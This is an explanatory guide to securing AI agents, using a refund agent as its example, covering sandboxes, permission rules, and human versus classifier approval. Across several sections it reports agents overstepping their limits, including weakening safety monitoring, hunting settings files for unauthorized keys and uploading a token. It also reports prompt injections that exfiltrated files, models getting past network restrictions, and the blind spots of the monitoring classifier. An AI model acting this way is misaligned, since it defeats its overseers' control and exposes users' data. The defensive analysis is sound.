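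An agent limited to one folder may still be able to reach files outside it, because the folder can contain links to files elsewhere on the computer. This can happen if the software checks the location of the link instead of the location of the file. Anthropic advises following the link first and then checking where it leads.

### Which parts belong inside

In the first version of Cowork, the whole harness ran inside the virtual machine. This was very secure in one respect, because no program outside could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. It reports that this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits which files and connections any code the agent runs can use.

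AISI uses the same arrangement for Inspect, its software for testing models. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI notes that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect's code through injection. A harness outside the sandbox should therefore treat everything the sandbox returns as untrusted, including a script's error messages.

This arrangement would also suit the refund agent, because the scripts need no connections when the harness is outside the sandbox. If the harness were inside, the sandbox would have to allow connections to the order database, the payment service and the email server.

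Anthropic also moved some of Cowork's connectors, which link Claude to other programs on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it, and some didn't work there. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't contain them. A company that uses Cowork has to decide which connectors to trust.

### Before the user agrees

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three ways code could run before the user had answered. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, and those settings could include commands to run automatically. Someone who opened a stranger's project just to review it could end up running the stranger's code.

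The problem arose before any sandbox limits applied, so the sandbox didn't cause it. Anthropic fixed all three faults by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running a project's settings. Companies building their own agents can apply the same rule to anything the software opens at startup.

### What an approved domain allows

Cowork's permitted connection to Anthropic's servers let files out of the sandbox. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a malicious workspace file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the destination was Anthropic.

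Anthropic added another proxy, which lets a request through to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the token issued to that Cowork session, so an upload to someone else's account now fails.

Anthropic now treats each entry on the approved list as permission to use everything reachable through that domain, which is much better than its earlier view of the list as a set of safe places. If the shop lets scripts contact an online spreadsheet service, a script can write to a stranger's spreadsheet as well as the shop's own. If it approves the email server, a script can email anyone. The shop should instead allow the particular action it needs, for example by having the harness send email only to the address on the order. OpenAI's published example of its own network policy automatically allows every subdomain of openai.com, which by this reasoning gives a lot of access.

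Perplexity, the company behind an AI search engine, also found that its network limits were weaker than its virtual machine. In October 2026 it made its sandbox, SPACE, open source, as Albergotti reported in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (2026). SPACE runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (2026) summarizes a test of it with nine models:

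| Limit | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Virtual machine | No escapes to the host computer |
| Network restrictions | Four models got past them, in 11 of 54 runs |

Perplexity has since repaired the network gateway. The limit failed in 11 of 54 runs, about 20 percent, which is far too often for a limit that is supposed to hold every time. If the same 54 runs also tested the virtual machine, the rule of three puts its escape rate at no more than about 5.6 percent, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that nothing can get out.

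### Hidden from security software

Many companies install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer. When such companies evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine used to contain Claude also blocked the security software from monitoring activity inside it, so all of Claude's activity looks like a single process from outside.

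As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. A theft may also look legitimate in the logs. If injected instructions lead an agent to send data through an approved service, the logs show only a successful, authorized request.

Codex can export a record of users' requests, approvals, tool results and blocked connections. OpenAI uses these records to work out why Codex did something that set off a security alert. An AI agent reads them first and passes its analysis to the security team. The export is off by default, and a Codex installation with no network access can't send its logs until someone makes an exception. The refund agent's harness runs outside the sandbox and handles every script and result, so it can keep its own log of them.

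### Standard parts and custom parts

The gVisor containers, virtual machines and other standard components in Anthropic's products held. The failures were in software Anthropic had written around them, including the proxy that approved the upload and the startup code that read settings too early. Similarly, in SPACE, Firecracker held but the network controls failed.

Anthropic's explanation is that attackers have been trying to break the standard components for years, while the custom ones are new. When it reviewed claude.ai, it therefore spent most of its effort on the newer components. That priority is sensible, but the Trail of Bits escape shows that standard components deserve some attention too. The shop should at least install their security updates promptly.

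Developers can rarely avoid custom parts altogether. Anthropic fixed the leak that ran through its own servers by adding another custom proxy. It had to put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from others. A misbehaving agent can probably attack a proxy there more easily than one outside.

### Four tests that the sandbox must pass

The shop can test the sandbox without the model by running forbidden commands in it directly. Codex has a command for this. As with the payment cap, conventional tests are enough, and the shop should reject the sandbox after a single failure.

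| Test | What the tester does | The sandbox passes if | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden write | Tries to change the shop's price list from inside | The real price list is unchanged | A write to the results folder succeeds |
| Forbidden connection | Sends a request from inside to a server the shop controls | The server receives nothing | The same request from outside arrives |
| Missing credential | Stores a fake key beside the real one, then searches for it from inside | The search finds nothing | The same search from outside finds it |
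| Sandbox unavailable | Disables the sandbox and starts the agent | The agent refuses to run any script | The agent runs scripts when the sandbox is on |

The controls matter because a test can pass for the wrong reason. For example, if the shop's server is down, a forbidden connection will fail even without a sandbox.

The forbidden write is easy to automate:

```python
def test_forbidden_write():
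    before = read_file("/srv/shop/prices.csv")
    run_in_sandbox("echo test > /srv/shop/prices.csv")
    assert read_file("/srv/shop/prices.csv") == before
```

The test reads the real file from outside the sandbox. Its result doesn't depend on whether the command reported an error, because in a container or virtual machine the command may succeed by writing to a private copy, which is harmless.

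The best evidence of whether a forbidden connection got through comes from the receiving end. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compares an agent in a virtual machine alone, an agent with a network policy alone and an agent with both. In each case, a separate server logs the data that reaches it, so the testers don't have to rely on the agent's account.

The search for the fake key should cover files and also environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to every program it starts. Developers often store keys in these variables. The shop should never use a real key for this test, because a failure would expose it.

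Testers are most likely to skip the fourth test, and a default setting can make an agent fail it. As of May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start, the agent showed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox. If the agent runs on a server overnight, there may be nobody watching to see the warning. A company has to turn on the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make the agent stop instead of continuing.

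Such failures can happen on ordinary machines. On Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs until an administrator adds an exception. Codex's sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container. The shop should therefore run all four tests on the servers the agent will use, under the same user account, because a pass on a developer's laptop proves little about those servers.

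The tests should also cover every tool that can reach files or the network. In Claude Code, the sandbox blocks a shell command that tries to overwrite the price list, but the built-in editing tool doesn't go through the sandbox, so the shop needs a permission rule to block edits made with that tool.

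## Writing permission rules that ordinary code can enforce

Suppose hidden text in a receipt makes the refund agent email a customer's order history to a stranger. The sandbox limits what the agent's scripts can reach, so they can't send email, but the harness runs the agent's email tool outside the sandbox. A permission rule can block that email because it decides whether a tool call may run, based on the tool and its arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a refund.

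*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Code that enforces permission rules can check the recipient of an email, but it can't determine what a long Python script will do.

### Why instructions aren't enough

If the shop only writes its policy into the model's instructions, the agent may still break it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to lead it into breaking a policy. The agent made forbidden tool calls in more than 98 percent of these situations without the policy, and in 13 to 15 percent with the policy in its instructions.

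Such violations are easy to miss because many tools accept any well-formed call. In the airline simulation of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the airline's policy forbids it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026) found that 78 percent of a small, older model's failures on these tasks left wrong data in the database without producing an error. They added four checks, written in ordinary code, that ran before the tools changed anything, and the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent.

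The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already blocked forbidden changes. A simple rule therefore often belongs in the tool itself, as the refund cap belongs in the payment software.

### Allow, ask and deny

A permission rule has one of three results. "Allow" runs the call, "deny" returns an error to the model, and "ask" holds the call until a person or a classifier decides.

Several rules can match the same call, so their order matters. Suppose one rule allows refunds up to $100 and another denies refunds once the day's total would pass $2,000. Software that stopped at the allow rule would never apply the daily limit. The safest order is to check deny rules first, then rules that ask a person for approval, then allow rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system for controlling agents' tool calls, also checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, and it blocks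 any call that matches neither.

Blocking by default makes mistakes easier to notice. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool, and someone will soon complain. If tools were allowed by default, the new tool would work without any limits, and perhaps nobody would notice the missing rule.

This is a short policy for the refund agent:

```python
def decide(tool, args, order, paid_today):
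    # Deny
    if tool == "issue_refund" and paid_today + args["amount"] > 2000:
        return "deny"
    # Ask
    if tool == "issue_refund" and args["amount"] > 100:
        return "ask"
    # Allow
    if tool in ("look_up_order", "run_script"):
        return "allow"
    if tool == "issue_refund" and args["amount"] > 0:
        return "allow"
    if tool == "send_email" and args["to"] == order.email:
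        return "allow"
    # No rule matched
    return "deny"
```

The harness reads `order` (the order the customer wrote about) and `paid_today` from the shop's database, not from the model's text. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle in a system that turns written policies into rules. The system accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't get a tool call allowed by writing that the customer approved it.

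Three tool calls show how the policy works:

1. The agent calls `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=40)` when the shop has paid out $600 that day. The new total would be $640, so the deny rule doesn't match. The amount is too small for the ask rule. An allow rule matches, and the harness makes the payment.
2. The agent calls `issue_refund(order=1077, amount=180)`. The new total would be $820, which is within the limit, but the ask rule matches and the harness holds the call. If the shop had already paid out $1,900, the deny rule would have matched first and the request would never have reached an approver.
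3. The agent calls `send_email` with a stranger's address. No deny or ask rule mentions email, and the allow rule requires the address on the order. Nothing matches, so the harness refuses the call.

The wrong $55 refund for the cracked lamp would still go through.

An approval should cover only the call that the approver saw. In Yu and colleagues' system, an approval expires after one attempt, even if the attempt fails, so the agent can't retry with a different amount. The shop's payment software should also recheck the daily total just before paying, since an approval may take hours. It must now accept approved refunds above $100, which the simple cap would have rejected.

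When the harness refuses a call, the error message should give the reason so that the agent can try something else. How well this works depends on the task. In their paper on *Sapien*, a policy system from Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that agents resolved 84 percent of blocked actions within one retry on long office tasks. On short tasks, only 31 percent of refusals were followed by an allowed call, because the blocked call was usually the payment or email the user had asked for and the agent had no other way to finish.

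### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. This reduces its blast radius, which is the most damage it could do. The refund agent needs to read orders, but a staff member's login might also let it change prices.

Agents sometimes use credentials in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another agent got a login error partway through a task and searched settings files for other keys it could use.

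The refund agent should therefore have its own identity instead of borrowing an employee's. The shop can then identify the agent's actions in the logs and cut off its access without locking out any staff. Its credentials should also expire quickly. At the start of each request, the shop's login server could issue a token that lets the agent read only the requesting customer's orders for 15 minutes. A thief would have little time to use the token and couldn't open another customer's records with it. The database enforces this limit even if the rules in the harness contain a bug.

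The shop doesn't have to invent such tokens. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider using existing standards for agents. These include OAuth, which many websites use to give other programs limited access to an account, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. Booth and colleagues also want to link each agent to the person it acts for, so that someone remains accountable for its actions.

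### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own rules can allow itself anything. It may do so without bad intentions, because changing a rule can look like the quickest way to finish a blocked task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts, blocks the agent's attempts to change its own permission settings.

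The shop should keep the policy file somewhere the agent can't write to, and have a second employee review every change. It also has to protect the data the rules use. For example, the email rule compares the recipient with the address on the order. If the agent had a tool for updating customers' contact details, it could change the address first and then send the email without breaking the rule.

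### AgentSpec, Progent and CaMeL

The refund agent does one job, so one fixed policy can cover all its requests. A general assistant is harder to restrict. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, sending money is right when a user asks for a refund to last week's payer, but theft when the user only wanted an inbox summary. Three research systems from 2025 enforce rules outside the model but differ in how they obtain those rules.

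In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), people write rules that each name a triggering event, a condition to check and an action to take. For example, before an agent transfers money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. AgentSpec also intercepted over 90 percent of risky programs written by a coding agent.

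The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so these results don't measure protection against risks nobody anticipated. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote from a few examples caught 87 percent of the risky code in cases the model hadn't seen.

Progent has a language model write a policy for each task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to involve summarizing the inbox and posting the summary on Slack, so the model proposes a policy that allows those actions too. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

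A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests this condition. Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval. An injected email might persuade the model to add permission to forward the inbox, but the solver would detect the addition. Only 6 percent of updates in the experiments needed approval.

In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues approved every such update automatically to simulate a careless user. Even so, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the results of an assistant's tools, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

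*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Yu and colleagues found policies that fell short when they reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Nine of the 16 successful attacks involved the request to pay a bill "like last month". The request doesn't name an account, so a policy based on it can't specify where the money should go.

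CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data. It can't call any tools.
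3. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each piece of data with its source.
4. Before each tool call, a Python function examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Hidden text in a receipt might change the amount that the quarantined model reads, but it couldn't add an email to the refund agent's plan. The shop could also refuse any refund whose amount came from an attachment.

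CaMeL works less well when the plan depends on untrusted data, as with Alice's to-do list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that rules are hard to write for agents that operate a screen, because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer.

### Newer systems and what they cost

Several systems from 2026 check more than one tool call at a time. A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls. For last week's refund, it can require the agent to list the user's transactions first, then send money only to a payer on the list and only in the amount that payer sent. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

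*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for requirements about the order of events. Software can use it to check a whole plan in advance, including requirements that something must eventually happen. Schneider's monitor couldn't enforce those.

NOMOS starts from a company's written policy. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, and ordinary code repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent on τ²-bench's airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on its retail tasks. On the airline tasks, agents also succeeded more consistently across repeated runs.

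The table compares four systems on AgentDojo:

| System | Tested by | Successful attacks, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| CaMeL | Debenedetti and colleagues | almost none after | 84% → 77% |
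| Sapien | Tiffany and colleagues | 100% → 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |

Sapien's figures come from a much harsher test. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and counted an attack as successful if the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would carry it out. The banking comparison covers only 16 tasks, so the gap in usefulness between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance. CaMeL reduced usefulness by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

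Stricter policies can reduce task completion much more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies that track where data comes from, and both cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to below 1 percent. The agent completed 62.5 percent of ordinary tasks under one policy and only 33.2 percent under the other, compared with 83.7 percent under one of AgentDojo's own defenses.

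Writing a policy for each AgentDojo task also took Sapien 43 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, which is too slow for many customer service chats. Checking a fixed policy like the shop's takes microseconds.

Most of the attacks Sapien missed depended on meaning, such as a false statement in an email the agent was allowed to send. In NOMOS's banking test, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The policy allowed those payments, just as the shop's policy allows the $55 refund.

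### Matching the text instead of the effect

A rule that denies the shell command `rm`, which deletes files, won't stop a Python script from deleting the same files. Some of AgentSpec's checks have this weakness because they search the text of a program for suspicious commands. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is instead instructed to judge what an action would do. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier examines the program. But the classifier is a language model and can make mistakes. A sandbox that makes the files read-only prevents the deletion whichever command the agent uses.

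### Rules that allow too much

Someone tired of approval prompts might allow every command that starts with `python`, a rule that permits almost anything. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules like this one and rules that allow any shell command, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules is incomplete.

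Researchers have found no good way to write rules that check the arguments passed to general-purpose tools, such as a Python interpreter or a shell. Tiffany and colleagues removed the general Python tool from one of their two benchmarks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks general shell commands because it can't model their effects.

The refund policy allows `run_script` with any code. That is reasonable only because the sandbox gives the scripts so little access. If the scripts ran outside the sandbox, this rule would make the rest of the policy almost useless.

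### Harmful combinations of allowed calls

The refund policy has two gaps that don't show up when each call is checked separately. One is that the agent may look up any order and email the current customer, so a fraudster could ask about someone else's order and receive that person's address. Limiting lookups to the customer's own orders, in the rules or through the short-lived token, closes this gap.

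The other gap is in the approval limit. After the harness holds a $180 refund, the agent might issue two $90 refunds instead, neither of which needs approval. The ask rule should apply the $100 limit to the total refunded on the order, including earlier refunds.

A plain list of permitted tools misses many such combinations. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office tasks, Tiffany and colleagues devised attacks that misuse the tools each task needs. Lists of permitted tools blocked 32 percent of these attacks, while Sapien blocked 65 percent.

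### Rules that block the wrong calls

Faulty rules can also make an agent useless. In one NOMOS test, the language model was given an instruction to authenticate the user first, and turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. This included the two tools that identify the user, so no conversation could get past the first step. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 had structural faults that ordinary code could detect.

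Some faults show up only when a rule is run. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recordings of successful runs, where this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The shop can test a new rule the same way on its own recordings before turning it on.

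An evaluation of permission rules should also count each rule's correct and incorrect refusals separately. Of Reddy and colleagues' four checks, one was right all 161 times it blocked a call, and another was right only 5 percent of the time. The improvement in the overall success rate hid the second check's errors.

### Rules that silently do nothing

A misspelled rule may never match anything. In one of Sapien's policies, a limit named the wrong parameter and left the real one unrestricted. Missing data can also let through an action that a rule was meant to block. If a rule denies refunds on orders that the database marks as suspicious, and the mark is missing, the refund goes through. A rule that allows refunds only on orders marked as checked would block the refund if the mark were missing. Reddy and colleagues' software let a call run if a check crashed, to avoid blocking valid work,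 but a shop should block a payment if the check crashes.

Sometimes the whole policy fails to load. In September 2026, GitHub released a validator for the settings that companies use to control its Copilot coding agent, because badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". The consulting firm Convective, which quotes GitHub's explanation in *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, advises starting a new session after every change, checking which rules the agent loaded, and then trying some forbidden actions.

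*ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that deterministic rules can be wrong and recommends testing them like other software. The shop can write unit tests for `decide` and the caps. It can also deliberately break a rule, for example by changing 2,000 to 20,000, to see whether any test fails. Those tests could all pass while the live agent runs without a policy, so at least one test should send a forbidden call through the real harness.

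### Official guidance

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to a summary by the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), organizations should introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. They should also enforce strict privilege controls, manage agents' identities carefully, monitor agents continuously and maintain human oversight. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* adds a warning against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions.

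The refund agent handles both money and home addresses, so it isn't an ideal low-risk case. The shop could follow the advice by letting the agent only look up orders and draft replies at first, then allowing it to issue small refunds once its measured success rate is high enough.

NIST hasn't issued recommendations on agent identity yet. Its February concept paper set out questions and possible standards and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. As of November, NCCoE offered a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still inviting more. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The project is meant to produce a practical guide with working examples, mainly for agents that companies use internally.

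NIST asks how to apply least privilege to an agent whose necessary actions aren't fully predictable. For the refund agent, a short list of tools is a good answer. For a general assistant, Progent and Sapien are partial answers, but both depend on a language model to write the right policy.

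## Choosing between human and automated approval

The shop's policy holds the $180 refund on order 1077 because no rule can determine whether the refund is right. An approver has to read the customer's message and decide. The approver can be a staff member or a classifier, here a second language model that reads a proposed tool call and allows or blocks it.

Neither a human approver nor a classifier is a deterministic control, unlike the function `decide`. A person's answer depends on how tired they are, and a classifier's answer can change from one run to the next. The shop should therefore measure an approver's success rate, just as it should measure the agent's.

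### How people handle prompts

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which can prompt users for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and start 25 percent of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them, and OpenAI's automated reviewer does approve about 99 percent of the actions it checks. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of single actions, which is more informative than an approval rate alone. Some of those users probably preferred a different plan, but they must have read the one they rejected.

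Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands. They found that 64 percent said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and connected tools.

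Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approve some type of action without a close look. The figure for other developers is 67 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 percent against 43 percent), even after adjusting for how much each person used agents. Perhaps most worryingly, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

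Wu and colleagues' survey isn't representative. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished too quickly. The survey also relies on people's accounts of their own behavior, which are probably flattering. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners in which 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully and a third said they had become less careful over time.

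### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

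Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, having a person check whatever the classifier allowed would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, raising the total stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The person would still have had to read every harmless prompt.

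Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. But the drop fits the general finding that people stop reading warnings they see all day.

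Each tester reviewed only one command, so the 1,053 results are close to independent, and the 95 percent interval for the human rate is narrow, at 11.6 to 15.8 percent. The bigger doubts are about whether the test resembles real work. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In addition, Anthropic sells the classifier and commissioned the study.

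Anthropic's data from real use also favors the classifier, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own approval mode and a language model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier.

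People are better at catching bad actions when they see fewer prompts and a larger share of them are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action themselves, some left the decisions to a model, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Compared with the rule writers, those who approved each action blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreach, and the model blocked 14.5 points more. The 5.5-point difference between people and the model may well be due to chance.

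The standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under standing rules, so how well an ask rule protects the shop depends on the judgment of the person who answers.

### What the prompt shows

Some bad approvals happen because the permission prompt leaves out information the user needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and several steps later the agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong.

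*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four prompt designs. Twenty volunteers used each design, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
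| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full history as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the last design, the statement for the auditor's file explains that the attachment contains data from the full invoices. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, partly because 960 decisions by 80 people provide less evidence than 960 independent ones. The benefit of showing more information is clearer. Even so, volunteers who saw the best prompt approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, whereas in real work unsafe requests are much rarer and people expect them less.

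### How auto mode decides

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The classifier that replaces most approval prompts is one of several checks. Suppose a developer at the shop asks Claude Code to "clean up the old price files", and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder on a server the whole company uses.

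1. Claude Code applies its fixed permission rules first, but none of them matches the command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further checks, because the developer can review and undo those edits. Deleting a shared folder doesn't qualify.
3. A language model acts as a fast filter. It gives a one-word verdict, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. It flags the deletion.
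4. The same model then considers the command again, this time reasoning before it decides. The developer asked for a cleanup but never mentioned the shared server, so it blocks the command.
5. Claude Code tells the agent about the block. The agent might then list the old files and ask which ones to delete.

Most actions never reach step 4, which keeps the cost down.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, for example. Claude Code also hides the results of tool calls from the classifier, since a web page or file could contain text written to manipulate it. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstep. Without this information, however, the classifier can't always identify what a command affects. If the agent cancels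 "job 4417", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, can read tool results and look up missing facts, but it doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). It checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

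### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

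The reasoning check can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepts this tradeoff because developers would probably turn off a classifier that blocked 1 in 12 harmless actions.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, most blocks may be false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 tool calls were dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to make only one more attempt.

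The classifier's 17 percent miss rate for overreaching actions is the most important figure and the least certain. It comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of 9.4 to 29.7 percent. Narrowing the range to about 3 points either way would take roughly 600 cases, which are hard to collect because an agent has to overstep in a real session and somebody has to notice. The 52 cases don't include overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be better or worse at catching.

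The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, 4.4 to 7.3 percent. But Anthropic generated these leaks for the test, and they may not resemble the ones real agents cause.

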